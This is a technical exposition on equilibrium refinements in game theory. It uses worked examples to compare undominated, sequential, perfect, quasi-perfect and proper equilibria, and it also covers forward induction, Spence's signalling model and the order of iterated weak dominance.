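Hillas and Kohlberg's conclusion is still correct for the stricter test, as a smaller game with the same order of moves shows:

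| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 5, 4 | 5, 4 |
| B, then U | 6, 1 | 3, 0 |
| B, then D | 7, 0 | 0, 1 |

After B, player 2's best reply is L to U and R to D, while player 1's best reply is D to L and U to R. In the subgame's only equilibrium, player 1 chooses U with probability 1/2, which makes player 2 indifferent, and player 2 chooses L with probability 3/4, which makes player 1 indifferent. This equilibrium gives player 1 an expected payoff of 5.25, so player 1 chooses B in the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

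However, T is also part of many Nash equilibria. If player 2 plans L with probability *l*, player 1 expects 3 + 3*l* from B and U, and 7*l* from B and D. Neither exceeds 5 when *l* is at most 2/3. Player 2 gets 4 after T whatever they planned, so T forms an equilibrium with any *l* from 0 to 2/3.

Weak dominance removes none of these equilibria. T is the only best reply if *l* is below 2/3. For player 2, L is optimal if U is at least as likely as D after B, R is optimal if D is at least as likely as U, and any mixture is optimal if the two are equally likely. All of these strategies are therefore best replies to full-support beliefs.

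In the equilibrium (T, R), player 2 has to believe that player 1 would probably play D after B. But if player 2 plays R, player 1 gets 0 from D and 3 from U. The full-support belief concerns the complete strategies "B, then U" and "B, then D". Both have probability zero in the equilibrium, so the equilibrium doesn't determine which is more likely. (T, R) is also weakly sequential, with D as the prediction for player 1's excluded information set, but it is not sequential.

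Accidental ties don't explain this, because (T, R) would remain an undominated equilibrium if the payoffs at the endpoints changed slightly. Van Damme makes the same observation about a similar game.

### Is player 2's belief reasonable?

Player 2's belief in (T, R) is easier to defend than it looks. A player 1 who expected L with probability above 3/4 would choose B and then D. Player 2 could therefore take B as a sign that player 1 was rational but wrongly expected L, in which case R is the right response.

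Small doubts about payoffs can justify the same belief. Suppose there is a tiny chance that player 1 gets 8 from B followed by D, whatever player 2 does, and only player 1 knows whether this is so. A player 1 with this payoff chooses B and then D. If the ordinary player 1 chooses T, player 2 infers from B that D will follow and plays R. T is then the best choice for the ordinary player 1. Van Damme describes a general result by Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine that justifies a class of strategic-form perfect equilibria in this way, even though some of them are not subgame perfect.

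Hillas and Kohlberg defend the subgame perfect answer by testing the claim that a rational player 1 would choose T. They suppose that a rational player 1 chooses B instead and ask what could follow. If every equilibrium after B is worth more to player 1 than T, player 1 would choose B, and the claim fails. In the small game, the only equilibrium after B is worth 5.25 to player 1. This argument is persuasive if the players would form correct expectations about each other after B. That is a substantial assumption, because a choice of B would show that they had disagreed about how the game would start.

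A restriction on player 2's belief can remove T without assuming equilibrium in the subgame. *On Forward Induction* (Govindan and Wilson, 2009) requires players to attribute unexpected moves, where possible, to strategies that are optimal in some weakly sequential equilibrium with the same outcome. If player 1 knew the outcome was supposed to be T, they must have expected L with probability at most 2/3. D is then worth at most 14/3, which is less than 5, while U can be worth exactly 5, so a player 1 who chose B must have intended U. Player 2 should therefore respond with L, and player 1 gains by choosing B. So player 2's belief in D makes sense if player 1 may have been wrong about the outcome, but not if player 1 was only unsure of player 2's response to B.

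### Three players and linked mistakes

With three players, an undominated equilibrium can fail even where a player's own strategy doesn't exclude the information set. Hillas and Kohlberg discuss an example from *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. Player 1 chooses T, which gives the move to player 3, or B, which gives it to player 2. Player 2 can end the game with R or pass the move to player 3 with L. Player 3 chooses U or D without knowing which of them passed the move. The columns show the plans of players 2 and 3.

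| | L and U | R and U | L and D | R and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 2 | 3, 2, 2 |
| B | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

Suppose first that player 1 plays T for certain. Player 3 then chooses D. If player 2 plans R with probability *r*, B would give player 1 a payoff of 4 − 3*r*, so T is optimal if *r* is at least 1/3. This gives a continuum of equilibria with the outcome (3, 2, 2).

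Now suppose that player 1 plays B with positive probability, and let *d* be the probability of D. If *d* is above 1/4, player 2 prefers L, which is worth 4*d*, to R, which is worth 1. B is then worth 4*d* to player 1 and T only 3*d*, so player 1 never plays T. But player 3 would then choose U, making *d* zero, so *d* must be at most 1/4. T is therefore worth at most 3/4 to player 1, while B is worth 1 when player 2 best responds, so player 1 plays B for certain. If player 2 ever chose L, player 3 would choose U for certain and player 2 would then prefer R, so player 2 always chooses R. This gives a second continuum, with the outcome (1, 1, 1) and any *d* from 0 to 1/4.

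Weak dominance removes no equilibrium from either continuum. Each player has two pure strategies, and each is strictly better than the other against some combination of the opponents' strategies. With only two pure strategies, this also means no mixture is dominated.

Yet R looks like a mistake in the equilibria with outcome (3, 2, 2). Player 3 plans D, so if player 2 got to move, player 2 would get 4 from L and only 1 from R. Player 2 moves only once and so cannot exclude their own information set, which means these equilibria are not even weakly sequential. Subgame perfection doesn't remove them, because player 3's information set prevents a subgame from starting at player 2's decision point.

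The guarantee about beliefs still applies, so some full-support belief must make R optimal. Here is one for player 2:

| | U | D |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0.005 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.005 |

Before the game, player 2 is almost certain that player 1 will play T and gives a probability of 0.975 to player 3 playing D. If player 1 then plays B, the probability of U becomes 0.02/0.025 = 0.8, and the probability of D falls to 0.2. L now has an expected payoff of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 and R has a payoff of 1, so R is optimal. R is optimal only because player 2's belief links a mistake by player 1 to a mistake by player 3. If player 2 treated the two mistakes as independent, D would still have probability 0.975 after B, and L would have an expected payoff of 3.9.

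The averaging argument from the two-player case fails at the same point. Player 2 can average this belief with the equilibrium strategies and get a full-support belief that is arbitrarily close to equilibrium. But that belief is still correlated, and perfect equilibrium allows only independent mistakes. With independent mistakes, player 3 still chooses D almost always when player 1 plays B by mistake, so player 2 should play L, and none of the equilibria with outcome (3, 2, 2) is perfect.

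All of the equilibria with outcome (1, 1, 1) are perfect, because player 3 can be indifferent between U and D if player 2 slips to L about twice as often as player 1 slips to T. Perfection therefore keeps this outcome and rejects the one that gives everyone more. The higher payoffs are not a reason to keep the rejected outcome, because player 1 chooses T only if player 2 plans R often enough.

Whether the linked belief is sensible depends on how player 2 explains B. In the other continuum of equilibria, player 1 plays B and player 3 usually plans U. Hillas and Kohlberg's defence of correlated beliefs therefore applies if player 2 takes B as a sign that people tend to play these equilibria. But if player 1 just played B by mistake, it gives player 2 no reason to change their mind about player 3.

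Doubts about payoffs can also produce the link. Suppose there is a tiny probability that both player 1 gets 5 from any play that begins with B and player 3 gets 3 from any play that ends with U. Players 1 and 3 know when these payoffs apply, but player 2 does not. When they apply, players 1 and 3 choose B and U, so after B player 2 expects U and chooses R. With their ordinary payoffs, players 1 and 3 can then choose T and D. If player 1's and player 3's payoffs were unusual independently of each other, player 2 would learn nothing about player 3 from B, and R would no longer be optimal. Van Damme notes that Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine obtained a larger set of equilibria when the players' private information could be correlated.

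One could require independent beliefs. Hillas and Kohlberg consider strategic-form perfection a reasonable way to express admissibility with more than two players, and they cite a definition by Jean-François Mertens that leads to it when beliefs are independent. But perfection is much harder to check than undominated play. Miltersen (2008), in *Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard*, proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a pure-strategy equilibrium of a three-player game in strategic form is perfect, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. Checking whether the same equilibrium is undominated takes one linear program per player.

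*The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium* (2014) shows that finding an approximate perfect equilibrium is no harder, up to a polynomial factor, than finding an approximate Nash equilibrium. The extra difficulty is in checking a proposed equilibrium, which requires deciding whether any pattern of independent mistakes supports it.

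## Equilibria that are undominated and optimal at every information set

An undominated equilibrium can include a foolish plan at an information set that play never reaches. Conversely, a sequential equilibrium can use weakly dominated strategies, as (Stay, Stay) showed. This also happens in the tie game, which has no hidden moves. Player 1 either takes a payoff of 1 for each player or asks player 2 to choose. Player 2 then picks Right, which gives each player 1, or Wrong, which gives each 0.

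| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Ask | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Player 2 prefers Right, so Take and Ask are both worth 1 to player 1. Ask and Right therefore form a sequential equilibrium. But Take weakly dominates Ask, because Take still yields 1 if player 2 chooses Wrong, while Ask yields less.

In a sequential equilibrium, a player can be unsure what the others have done, but not what they will do next. Weak dominance also allows for future mistakes, which can be a reason to give the opponent the move. *Practical Performance of Refinements of Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Lisý, 2014) includes a zero-sum game in which player 1 can either end the game with a payoff of 0 or let player 2 decide whether player 1 gets 0 or 1. Letting player 2 decide weakly dominates stopping, because player 1 gets at least 0 and might get 1. Sequential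 equilibrium allows either move, because player 1 expects player 2 to choose 0.

Being undominated and being optimal at every information set are therefore independent. *Sequential irrationality and perfect equilibria* (Farina, 2024) illustrates this with a card game. Player 1 either quits or offers player 2 $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of spades. Player 1 quits in every equilibrium, so player 2 can plan either guess. Weak dominance removes the plan to guess "ace", which wins only one time in 52.

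Now suppose that player 1 can still give away the $1,000 after a wrong guess. Player 1 might do this only when the wrong guess was "ace". Guessing "ace" would then earn $1,000 for certain, compared with an average of about $981 for "not the ace", so guessing "ace" is no longer dominated. It still isn't part of a sequential equilibrium, because player 1 would never want to give the money away.

### Two ways to allow for mistakes

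Selten's extensive-form perfect equilibrium of 1975 requires optimal choices when every move in the tree has a small chance of happening by mistake. Etessami (2014), in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium*, uses an equivalent definition due to Roger Myerson. For a small *ε*, consider strategies that meet two conditions:

- Every move at every information set has positive probability.
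- A move has probability at most *ε* unless it is a best choice at its information set, holding fixed all probabilities elsewhere, including those of the player's own later mistakes.

An extensive-form perfect equilibrium is a limit of such strategies as *ε* goes to zero. Since the definition applies to each information set separately, these equilibria are exactly the perfect equilibria of the agent form.

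In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, which van Damme introduced in 1984, players ignore their own possible later mistakes. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, define it as the limit of a sequence of strategy combinations in which every move has positive probability. In the equilibrium, a player may use a move at an information set only if it begins a plan for the rest of the game that is optimal against the opponents' strategies in every member of the sequence.

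Both concepts remove Ask from the tie game. If player 2 chooses Wrong with probability *ε*, Ask is worth 1 − *ε* and Take is worth 1. Player 1 has no later move at which to make a mistake.

Extensive-form perfection and quasi-perfection can differ if a player moves twice. In the task game, extensive-form perfection allows player 1 to pass the task if player 1's own mistakes are more likely than player 2's, while quasi-perfection requires player 1 to keep it. In the delay game, only quasi-perfection allows waiting.

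Farina describes a way to compute the two kinds of equilibrium that shows this difference. For extensive-form perfection, each move must have probability at least *ε* at its information set. If player 1 keeps the task with probability *k*, the sequence "Keep, then Wrong" has probability at least *εk*, so keeping the task more often forces player 1 to make more mistakes.

For quasi-perfection, the minimum probability applies to whole sequences of a player's moves and is *ε*ⁿ for a sequence of *n* moves. Player 1 must therefore play "Keep, then Wrong" with probability at least *ε*², however often player 1 keeps the task. Keeping the task more often adds no risk, but passing it more often does, because player 2 chooses Wrong with probability at least *ε*.

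A quasi-perfect equilibrium is both sequential and undominated. It is sequential because Bayes' rule gives beliefs at every information set along the sequence, and moves that are optimal throughout the sequence remain optimal in the limit. It is undominated because each player's whole strategy is a best reply to opponents who use every move with positive probability.

For example, quasi-perfection removes the equilibrium (T, R) from the previous section. Player 1 must plan to play U after B, since that is the best reply to R, and player 2 should then choose L.

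Van Damme proved that every finite game with perfect recall has a quasi-perfect equilibrium. The proof relies on Myerson's proper equilibria, in which a worse mistake is always far less likely than a less serious one. As *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) explains, one can find a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a game tree by finding a proper equilibrium of its strategic form. Etessami gives a more direct proof, based on a fixed-point theorem.

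### Mertens's voting game

Mertens (1995), in *Two examples of strategic equilibrium*, showed that some games have no undominated extensive-form perfect equilibrium. In his example, two players vote in secret on which of them will do an effortless task. Both get 1 if the player who does it chooses Right and 0 if that player chooses Wrong.

If both vote for the same player, that player does the task. If both vote for themselves, a coin toss decides who does it, and the winner does not learn that there was a tie. If each votes for the other, an outsider does the task and always does it correctly.

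A player can end up with the task only after voting for themselves, so each player has three distinct plans. The table shows the payoff both players receive.

| | Self, then Right | Self, then Wrong | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self, then Right | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Self, then Wrong | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 1 | 0 | 1 |

"Self, then Right" is never worse than Other, and it is better if the opponent plans "Self, then Wrong". It also weakly dominates "Self, then Wrong". It is therefore each player's only weakly dominant strategy, and both players use it in the only undominated equilibrium.

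However, this equilibrium is not extensive-form perfect. Suppose players 1 and 2 choose Wrong by mistake with small probabilities *e*₁ and *e*₂, and player 2 votes for themselves with probability *v*, strictly between 0 and 1.

1. If player 1 votes for themselves, the expected payoff is *v*(1 − (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/2) + (1 − *v*)(1 − *e*₁).
2. If player 1 votes for player 2, it is *v*(1 − *e*₂) + (1 − *v*).
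3. The first minus the second is *v*(*e*₂ − *e*₁)/2 − (1 − *v*)*e*₁.
4. If *e*₁ is at least as large as *e*₂, this difference is negative, so player 1 votes for player 2 as often as possible. If *e*₂ is at least as large as *e*₁, the same argument makes player 2 vote for player 1.

At least one of these conditions always holds, so as the mistakes vanish, at least one player must end up voting for the other with certainty. Every extensive-form perfect equilibrium therefore includes a weakly dominated strategy.

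In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, player 1 ignores the possibility of choosing Wrong by mistake later. Setting *e*₁ to zero in step 3 leaves *ve*₂/2, which is positive, so player 1 votes for themselves. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so the undominated equilibrium is the only quasi-perfect one.

Blume and Meier report that Mertens concluded quasi-perfection seems "far superior to the original unqualified perfection itself". Govindan and Wilson prefer it to sequential equilibrium because it ensures that a player's plan from each information set onward is admissible. Their theory uses quasi-perfect equilibrium to represent backward induction, which means working out optimal play from the end of the tree.

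The dominated votes have some justification if the players really do make mistakes. With equal error rates *e*, electing the outsider gives both players 1, while electing either player gives them 1 − *e*. But a known risk of error should then be part of the game's description, and a player could no longer reliably carry out "Self, then Right". In the game as Mertens describes it, the players can trust themselves to choose Right, so the dominant strategy is the better recommendation.

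Extensive-form perfection also requires the two players to agree on how likely each of them is to make a mistake. Quasi-perfection does not, because each player ignores their own possible mistakes and takes only the opponent's into account. In *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016), quasi-perfection corresponds to common knowledge that players choose rationally, and perfection replaces this with a "local" kind of rationality that considers one move at a time.

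### Perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium

Blume and Meier's perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium removes both passing in the task game and waiting in the delay game. The construction has three steps:

1. Choose small probabilities *η* for mistakes by other players and *ξ* for the player's own mistakes at other information sets. Find an equilibrium of the agent form in which each agent's choice is a best reply once these mistakes are included.
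2. Let *ξ* go to zero while *η* stays fixed.
3. Let *η* go to zero.

If *ξ* equalled *η* throughout, the result would be extensive-form perfect equilibrium. Taking *ξ* to zero first makes a player's own mistakes infinitely less likely than other players' mistakes. In the voting game, *e*₁ vanishes before *e*₂ from player 1's point of view, so player 1 votes for themselves. The delay game has no other players, and the small risk *ξ* is enough to make the player take the money now.

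Blume and Meier prove that such an equilibrium always exists and is quasi-perfect. To show that it is quasi-perfect, suppose that after step 2 some player's move did not begin an optimal plan, and take the last such move on its path. The player's later moves are already optimal, so changing this one move would increase the player's payoff. The gain would remain for small enough *ξ*, which contradicts the best replies in step 1.

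The equilibrium is therefore undominated in the strategic form. It is also undominated in the agent form, because every move it uses is a best reply to strategies in which all other agents play each of their available moves with positive probability.

The table compares the concepts. "Keeps" means that at least one equilibrium of that kind includes the choice.

| Concept | Ask in the tie game | Pass in the task game | Wait in the delay game | Other in the voting game |
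|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Extensive-form perfect | removes | keeps | removes | keeps |
| Quasi-perfect | removes | removes | keeps | removes |
| Perfect quasi-perfect | removes | removes | removes | removes |

Despite its name, a perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium need not be extensive-form perfect. No concept can refine both perfect and quasi-perfect equilibrium and still select an equilibrium in every game, because the voting game has no equilibrium that is both. Blume and Meier prove this with a similar game of their own, and Etessami draws the same conclusion from Mertens's game.

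Avoiding both kinds of dominance requires the players to disagree about how likely the same events are. Player 1 considers their own future mistakes infinitely less likely than player 2 considers them. This believably describes overconfident people, but it fits less well with the idea of equilibrium as an assessment that everyone shares.

### Ties and generic payoffs

These distinctions all depend on ties. If player 1's payoff from Take in the tie game were slightly above 1, player 1 would choose Take in the only sequential equilibrium. If it were slightly below 1, player 1 would choose Ask, but Ask would no longer be dominated, because it would be strictly better than Take whenever player 2 chose Right.

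For any given tree, no sequential equilibrium uses a weakly dominated strategy, except possibly when the payoffs lie in a set of lower dimension, like a line in a plane. Lawrence Blume and William Zame proved in 1994 that sequential and extensive-form perfect equilibria use the same strategies when payoffs are generic, meaning outside such a set. Blume and Meier cite later work by Carlos Pimienta and Jian Shen, and by John Hillas and colleagues, that extends the result to quasi-perfect equilibria, which never use weakly dominated strategies.

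The converse is not true even for generic payoffs, as (T, R) showed.

The exceptions matter because, as Etessami points out, many natural games are not generic. The theorem lets the payoff at each endpoint vary separately, but in many applications the rules give the same payoff at many endpoints. For example, with three voters and two candidates, eight combinations of votes lead to only two results. If all three voters prefer candidate A, they can still all vote for B in a sequential equilibrium, because no single vote would change the winner.

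Small random changes to the payoffs would break these ties, but the voters would then care about the exact vote count as well as the winner. Auctions have similar ties, because a bidder who loses a standard sealed-bid auction gets nothing and pays nothing, whatever their losing bid was. In such games, testing separately for weak dominance is useful even after finding the sequential equilibria.

### Beliefs that quasi-perfection leaves open

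Quasi-perfection does not specify which mistake a player should assume led to an unexpected position. A game from Milchtaich, with the moves renamed, shows how much can depend on this. Player 1 chooses Out, A or B. After A or B, player 2 chooses X or Y without seeing which one player 1 chose.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

(Out, Y) is undominated and quasi-perfect if player 1 is more likely to choose B by mistake than A. If A is the more likely mistake, player 2 should choose X, and player 1 would then gain by not choosing Out. A and B always give player 1 the same payoff, so player 1's incentives give no reason to think either mistake is more likely.

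Milchtaich's agnostic sequential equilibrium requires strategies to be sequentially rational under every belief that is consistent in Kreps and Wilson's sense. (Out, Y) fails this test, but (A, X) passes because play reaches player 2's information set, where Bayes' rule allows only one belief.

One can check the condition by finding the smallest sets of unplanned moves that would bring play to the information set. Each set gives what Milchtaich calls a strongly consistent belief. When player 1 plans Out, the two beliefs of this kind are that A certainly happened and that B certainly happened. Every consistent belief is a weighted average of strongly consistent ones, so a move that is optimal under every strongly consistent belief is optimal under every consistent belief.

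The requirement is so strong that some games have no such equilibrium. If Out gives player 1 a payoff of 3 instead of 1, player 1 always chooses it and play never reaches player 2. Neither X nor Y is optimal under both beliefs, so no complete pair of strategies qualifies. Milchtaich's remedy is a set-valued version that leaves player 2's move unspecified but still predicts Out, the only move an observer would see.

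An agnostic sequential equilibrium can include a weakly dominated strategy, so the concept cannot replace weak dominance. In the tie game, player 2's information set contains only one decision point, so only one belief is possible. Ask and Right are optimal under that belief and form an agnostic sequential equilibrium, although Ask is weakly dominated. This happens because the concept allows for uncertainty about earlier moves, but not for player 1's uncertainty about what player 2 might do next.

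Ranking mistakes by how much they lower a player's payoff can narrow beliefs further. "Matching pennies on Christmas morning", a zero-sum game by Peter Bro Miltersen and Troels Bjerre Sørensen, is an example. Player 2 hides a penny heads up or tails up, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 by guessing correctly. Before the guess, player 2 can also give player 1 a gift of 1.

In equilibrium both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, and player 2 makes no gift. If player 2 makes one by mistake, quasi-perfection allows player 1 to guess heads every time, because heads and tails may be equally likely after the mistake. But player 2 could then hide tails and lose only the gift, whereas player 2 would lose 1.5 on average if player 1 guessed at random.

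A proper equilibrium of the strategic form rules this out. Suppose that after a gift, player 1 guesses heads with probability *h* > 1/2. Player 2 then loses 1 + *h* by giving a gift with heads, but only 2 − *h* by giving one with tails. In a proper equilibrium the smaller mistake must be far more likely, so player 1 should guess tails, which contradicts *h* > 1/2. The same argument rules out *h* < 1/2, so player 1 must guess heads and tails with equal probability.

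*The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (2026) shows that computing a proper equilibrium is as easy as computing a quasi-perfect one, up to a polynomial factor, and recommends aiming for the proper equilibrium, which is the stronger concept.

### Tests against opponents who make mistakes

Whether these refinements improve play against real opponents is an empirical question, and most of the literature argues from small examples built to make a point. In 2014, Čermák and colleagues carried out what they believed was the first thorough experimental comparison. They used three kinds of two-player zero-sum game:

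- Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds.
- Goofspiel, in which players bid their own cards for prize cards. There were four cards in each pack, and players learned who had won each round but not what the opponent had bid.
- Ten randomly generated games with three moves per player and three options at each move.

Some opponents used strategies from counterfactual regret minimization or Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by simulating play. Both algorithms were run for too few rounds to produce accurate strategies. The other opponents followed quantal response, a model of human error in which players are less likely to make mistakes that lower their payoff more.

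All the strategies tested were Nash equilibrium strategies, so none could lose more than the value of the game on average. For each opponent, the researchers calculated the best and worst results any Nash strategy could achieve and compared the refined strategies with both. The gap between best and worst was substantial, and the refined strategies typically did much better than the worst and came close to the best.

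The refinements differed very little from each other. In Leduc hold'em, where each player starts by putting in 1 chip, the largest difference between undominated, quasi-perfect and proper strategies was 0.03 chips per game against quantal response, 0.008 against tree search and 0.00006 against regret minimization. The refinements generally did almost as well as the best Nash strategy. The main exception was Goofspiel against tree search, where they all fell somewhat further behind.

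Čermák and colleagues concluded that undominated equilibrium is good enough in practice, and it is also the easiest to compute. One linear program finds the value of the game. A second finds an equilibrium strategy with the highest expected payoff against an opponent who plays uniformly at random. No strategy weakly dominates this one, because a strategy that did would also be an equilibrium strategy and would have a higher expected payoff against the random opponent.

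But this procedure picks a particular undominated equilibrium, and the result may not hold for others. In the card game with the optional gift, a player 1 who moves at random gives away the money after half of all wrong guesses. Guessing "ace" then earns about $510 and guessing "not the ace" about $990, so the procedure selects "not the ace", the sensible guess, even though weak dominance alone would allow both. The experiments therefore support undominated equilibrium combined with a reasonable full-support belief, in zero-sum games small enough for the researchers to compute all the refinements.

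That limit on size came partly from numerical problems, since computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium involves error probabilities too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. Farina describes a later method that he developed with Nicola Gatti and Tuomas Sandholm in 2018. It solves a linear program with a small fixed error probability and checks whether the same solution pattern would remain optimal for all smaller ones. If it would, the pattern gives the exact limit as the error probability goes to zero.

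*Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) proposes an equilibrium of the same name that adjusts a strategy only for mistakes the opponent has visibly made. The opponent must have a small chance of making the moves already seen, but is otherwise as rational as possible. Ganzfried proves that such an equilibrium always exists in two-player zero-sum games, and shows that in no-limit poker it leads to different play from the older refinements.

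In the Christmas game, an opponent who must give a gift with some small probability will hide whichever side of the penny costs less. Player 1's best response is to toss a coin, as in the proper equilibrium. But the opponent need not make every other possible mistake, so player 1's belief may lack full support. The definition therefore does not by itself guarantee, as quasi-perfection does, that a player avoids weakly dominated strategies.

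## Repeated elimination and beliefs about the other players' reasoning

A player who avoids weakly dominated strategies may still expect the other players to use them. In the following game, a segment of equilibria depends on such an expectation. Player 1 can end the game by choosing T, or can choose M or B. After M or B, player 2 chooses L or R without knowing which one player 1 chose.

| | L | R |
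|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| M | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *r* be the probability that player 2 plays R. Player 1's expected payoff is 4(1 − *r*) from M, *r* from B and 2 from T, so B is never a best reply. If player 1 plays M with positive probability, player 2 must choose L, and M is then better than T, which gives the equilibrium (M, L). If player 1 plays T for certain, player 2 is indifferent, and T is optimal as long as *r* is at least 1/2. The set of Nash equilibria is again an isolated point and a segment.

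No test described so far removes the segment's outcome. L is better than R against M and worse against B, so neither is dominated, and any mixture of them is a best reply to a full-support belief that makes M and B equally likely. The same belief at player 2's information set makes every equilibrium on the segment sequential, and equally likely mistakes make them all quasi-perfect. (T, R) is even a proper equilibrium. If player 2 plays R, player 1 loses 1 by choosing B instead of T and 2 by choosing M, so B is the more likely mistake, and R is the best reply to it.

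But T strictly dominates B. If player 2 realises this, the segment disappears:

1. B gives player 1 at most 1 and T gives 2, so delete B.
2. L and R tie against T, and L gives player 2 a payoff of 1 instead of 0 against M, so delete R.
3. M now gives player 1 a payoff of 4 and T gives 2, so delete T.

Only (M, L) is left. Step 2 requires player 2 to believe that player 1 avoids dominated strategies, and step 3 requires player 1 to believe that player 2 reasons in this way.

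Hillas and Kohlberg call this reasoning forward induction, because player 2 uses a past move to work out what a rational player 1 must be doing. In their version, player 1 first decides whether to end the game, and the two players then choose simultaneously. Splitting player 1's choice this way removed the bad segment from the first game with T, M and B, but it doesn't help here. (B, R) is an equilibrium of the new subgame and is worth only 1 to player 1, so ending the game with T is subgame perfect. However, a rational player 1 wouldn't give up a sure 2 and then play B, which gives at most 1.

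Battigalli (1997), in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*, considers an objection to this inference. In his example, player 1 would get her best payoff if player 2 thought that she had made a strictly dominated move when she had not, so she might try to look irrational. Battigalli answers by giving the players a ranked list of hypotheses about each other, from most to least demanding. Each player holds the most demanding hypothesis that still fits what has happened, and everyone knows this at the start. This makes the theory consistent, but it excludes such tricks by assumption. The game above doesn't need them to be excluded, since a player 1 who chooses M wants player 2 to draw the correct conclusion.

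### Job-market signalling

The same reasoning matters in Michael Spence's well-known 1973 model of education. A worker has productivity 1 or 2 and knows which. The worker chooses an amount of education *e*, which costs *e* divided by productivity and does not make the worker more productive. Employers see *e* but not productivity. They compete for workers, so the wage equals the productivity they expect.

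In a separating equilibrium, the two types choose different amounts. The low type gets a wage of 1 and so chooses no education. The high type chooses some *e* and gets a wage of 2. Two conditions must hold:

- The low type must not want to imitate the high type, so 2 − *e* ≤ 1, which means that *e* is at least 1.
- The high type must not prefer a wage of 1 without education, so 2 − *e*/2 ≥ 1, which means that *e* is at most 2.

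Every *e* from 1 to 2 is possible if employers assume that anyone with an unexpected amount of education has low productivity. At *e* = 1.8, for instance, the high type would like to study less, but employers would take 1.5 as a sign of low productivity.

Repeated deletion rules out that belief. Wages always lie between 1 and 2, whatever employers believe, so the low type gets at least 1 without education and at most 2 − *e* with it. Any *e* above 1 is strictly dominated for the low type, and *e* = 1 is weakly dominated. Once we delete these choices, employers must conclude that anyone who chooses an *e* of 1 or more has high productivity, and pay 2. The high type can then get 1.5 by choosing *e* = 1, more than any larger *e* yields. This leaves only *e* = 1 from the continuum of separating outcomes.

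The last step requires weak dominance if education comes in fixed units. With units of 0.1, strict dominance alone would also leave the outcome *e* = 1.1, because employers could still treat *e* = 1 as a sign of low productivity.

Both types may also choose the same amount, which is called pooling. If a share *h* of workers has high productivity, the pooling wage is 1 + *h*. The low type accepts pooling at *e* if 1 + *h* − *e* ≥ 1, so before deletion any *e* from 0 to *h* is possible. After deletion, the high type can secure 1.5 by choosing *e* = 1. Pooling therefore also requires 1 + *h* − *e*/2 ≥ 1.5, which means *e* ≤ 2*h* − 1.

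No pooling outcome meets this condition if fewer than half the workers have high productivity, but a continuum does if more than half do. With *h* = 3/4, the possible pooling values of *e* shrink from between 0 and 0.75 to between 0 and 0.5. Some outcomes in which the high type randomises between pooling and *e* = 1 also survive. Further rounds of deletion change nothing because, for any *e* below 1, both types would gain from choosing it if it raised their wage from 1 to 2.

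Pooling can be ruled out by a stronger version of forward induction, described by Hillas and Kohlberg, that also deletes strategies a player would never be willing to use given the proposed solution. Suppose *h* = 3/4 and nobody gets any education, so everyone earns 1.75. A low type who chose *e* = 0.4 would get at most 1.6, while a high type could get 1.8. Employers should therefore attribute *e* = 0.4 to the high type and pay 2, so the high type would deviate.

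But this compares the deviation with 1.75, which the worker gets only if pooling is the expected way to play. Battigalli points out that if the proposed solution fails such a test, players have less reason to use it to interpret deviations. Deleting dominated choices doesn't have this problem, because the low type loses by choosing *e* above 1, whatever the worker expected.

### When the order of deletion matters

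Repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies leaves the same strategies in any order in a finite game. With weak dominance, the order can determine the result, as a small game from Hillas and Kohlberg shows:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| M | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

T strictly dominates both M and B. If we delete only B, L weakly dominates R, because player 2 gets 0 from either against T and prefers L against M. Deleting R then leads to the payoffs (2, 0). If we delete only M instead, R weakly dominates L, and we end up with (1, 0). If we delete M and B together, both L and R remain.

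One can avoid the ambiguity by deleting every dominated strategy of every player in each round. This gives a single answer, but it treats all the strategies deleted in one round as equally implausible. Hillas and Kohlberg use a larger game to question that:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| C | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

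A weakly dominates C and D. After we delete both, X is player 2's best choice against A and B, and A is then player 1's best choice, so the result is (A, X). But against X, A and C both give player 1 a payoff of 1, while D gives 0. If players expect (A, X), C is therefore a more plausible deviation than D.

Suppose we therefore delete only D at first. A coin toss between X and Y gives player 2 a payoff of 1/2 against each remaining strategy, and Z gives 0, so we delete Z. A then weakly dominates B, so we delete B. Player 1 now gets 1 in every case, and player 2 prefers X against A and Y against C, so nothing else is dominated. This prediction is much weaker than (A, X).

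### Conditions that make the order irrelevant

The ambiguity in the smaller game arises because, when player 1 chooses T, player 2 gets 0 from both L and R, but player 1 gets 2 from one and 1 from the other. Marx and Swinkels (1997), in *Order independence for iterated weak dominance*, define a stricter relation that excludes such cases. One strategy nicely weakly dominates another if it weakly dominates it and, whenever the player choosing between them gets the same payoff from both, so does every other player.

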